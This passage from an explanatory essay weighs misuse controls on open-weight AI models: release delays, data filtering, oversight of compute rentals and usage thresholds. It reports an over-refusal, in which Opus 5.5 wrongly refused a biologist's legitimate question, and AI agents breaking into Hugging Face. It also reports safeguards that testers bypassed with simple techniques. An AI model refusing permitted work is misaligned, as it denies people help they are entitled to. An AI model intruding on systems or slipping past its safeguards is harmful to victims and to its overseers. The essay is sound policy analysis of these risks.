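It can also delay the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, then published them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Two weeks is enough time to repair a few urgent flaws, but it is short compared with a gap of several months. The model's safeguards also added little protection. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

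Governments could require more caution, but the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks doesn't yet seem to cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An American rule would also do little about models that Chinese companies publish.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on models that work with proteins. Filtering weakened the dangerous abilities and left others largely intact, but further training could sometimes restore them. This often takes much more computing than removing a model's refusals, so filtering may stop a casual user even if it doesn't stop a well-equipped laboratory. Filtering is probably less suitable for cybersecurity,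 because a model that knows nothing about software flaws would be bad at programming.

Companies that rent out computers could also control access, because the strongest open models are too large for a home computer. A company that runs the model for its customers can use accounts, set limits and monitor activity like any other provider, but one that rents out a bare machine may know only who is paying and for how many hours.

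A usage threshold on rented computing would not catch much hacking. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Any limit low enough to flag such a bill would flag nearly every customer. Requiring hosting companies to check every customer's identity would help investigators more, but customers could switch to a company in another country. They may soon not need a hosting company at all, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less.

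### What openness gives ordinary users

All these controls have drawbacks, because the features that make open models hard to police are often the reason people want them. A hospital can run one without sending patients' details to anyone else. A journalist can ask questions without showing identification. A small firm can adapt a model to its own work and know that the developer won't change or withdraw it. AISI, which warns about the risk of permanent misuse, also says that some safety research is possible only with access to a model's weights.

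Open models also reduce the harm done by false blocks, because people whom a provider's filter wrongly blocks can use an open model instead. The biologist whose question Opus 5.5 refused got a good answer from DeepSeek for five cents.

Defenders benefit as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, another expert quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't replace its computer systems that quickly.

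### When a substitute makes a threshold pointless

Even a perfect control can lower an attacker's chance of success only to what it would be with the best unrestricted substitute. The misuse uplift, as measured here, is the difference between that chance and the attacker's chance with the restricted model.

Dishonest job applicants who wanted cover letters would lose almost nothing by switching to an open model, since open models write good letters. A threshold against that kind of misuse is pointless, however well the provider enforces it, and it would still restrict honest applicants.

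The difference is larger for a task that only the newest models can do well, but its importance depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time with the restricted model and 10 per cent with an open one. Criminals who want data from any four companies would need to attack ten on average with the restricted model and forty with the open one. If each attempt costs tens of dollars in computing, they could afford the extra thirty. But they would work more slowly, and thirty more companies would have a chance to notice them and warn the others. A spy who wants the secrets of one particular company can't make up for a weaker model by attacking others, so the control could protect that company until open models catch up.

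A company that wants to copy the newest model loses even more by switching providers. Its best substitute is another provider's newest model, which probably has usage limits too, so a threshold still makes copying harder.

Driving attackers to other models also limits what defenders can learn. Anthropic could warn the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using its model. If a strict limit had driven them to an open-weight model, Anthropic would have had no records to study. When an open-weight model would serve an attacker nearly as well, a provider may therefore do more good by watching a suspicious account for a while than by refusing its next request.
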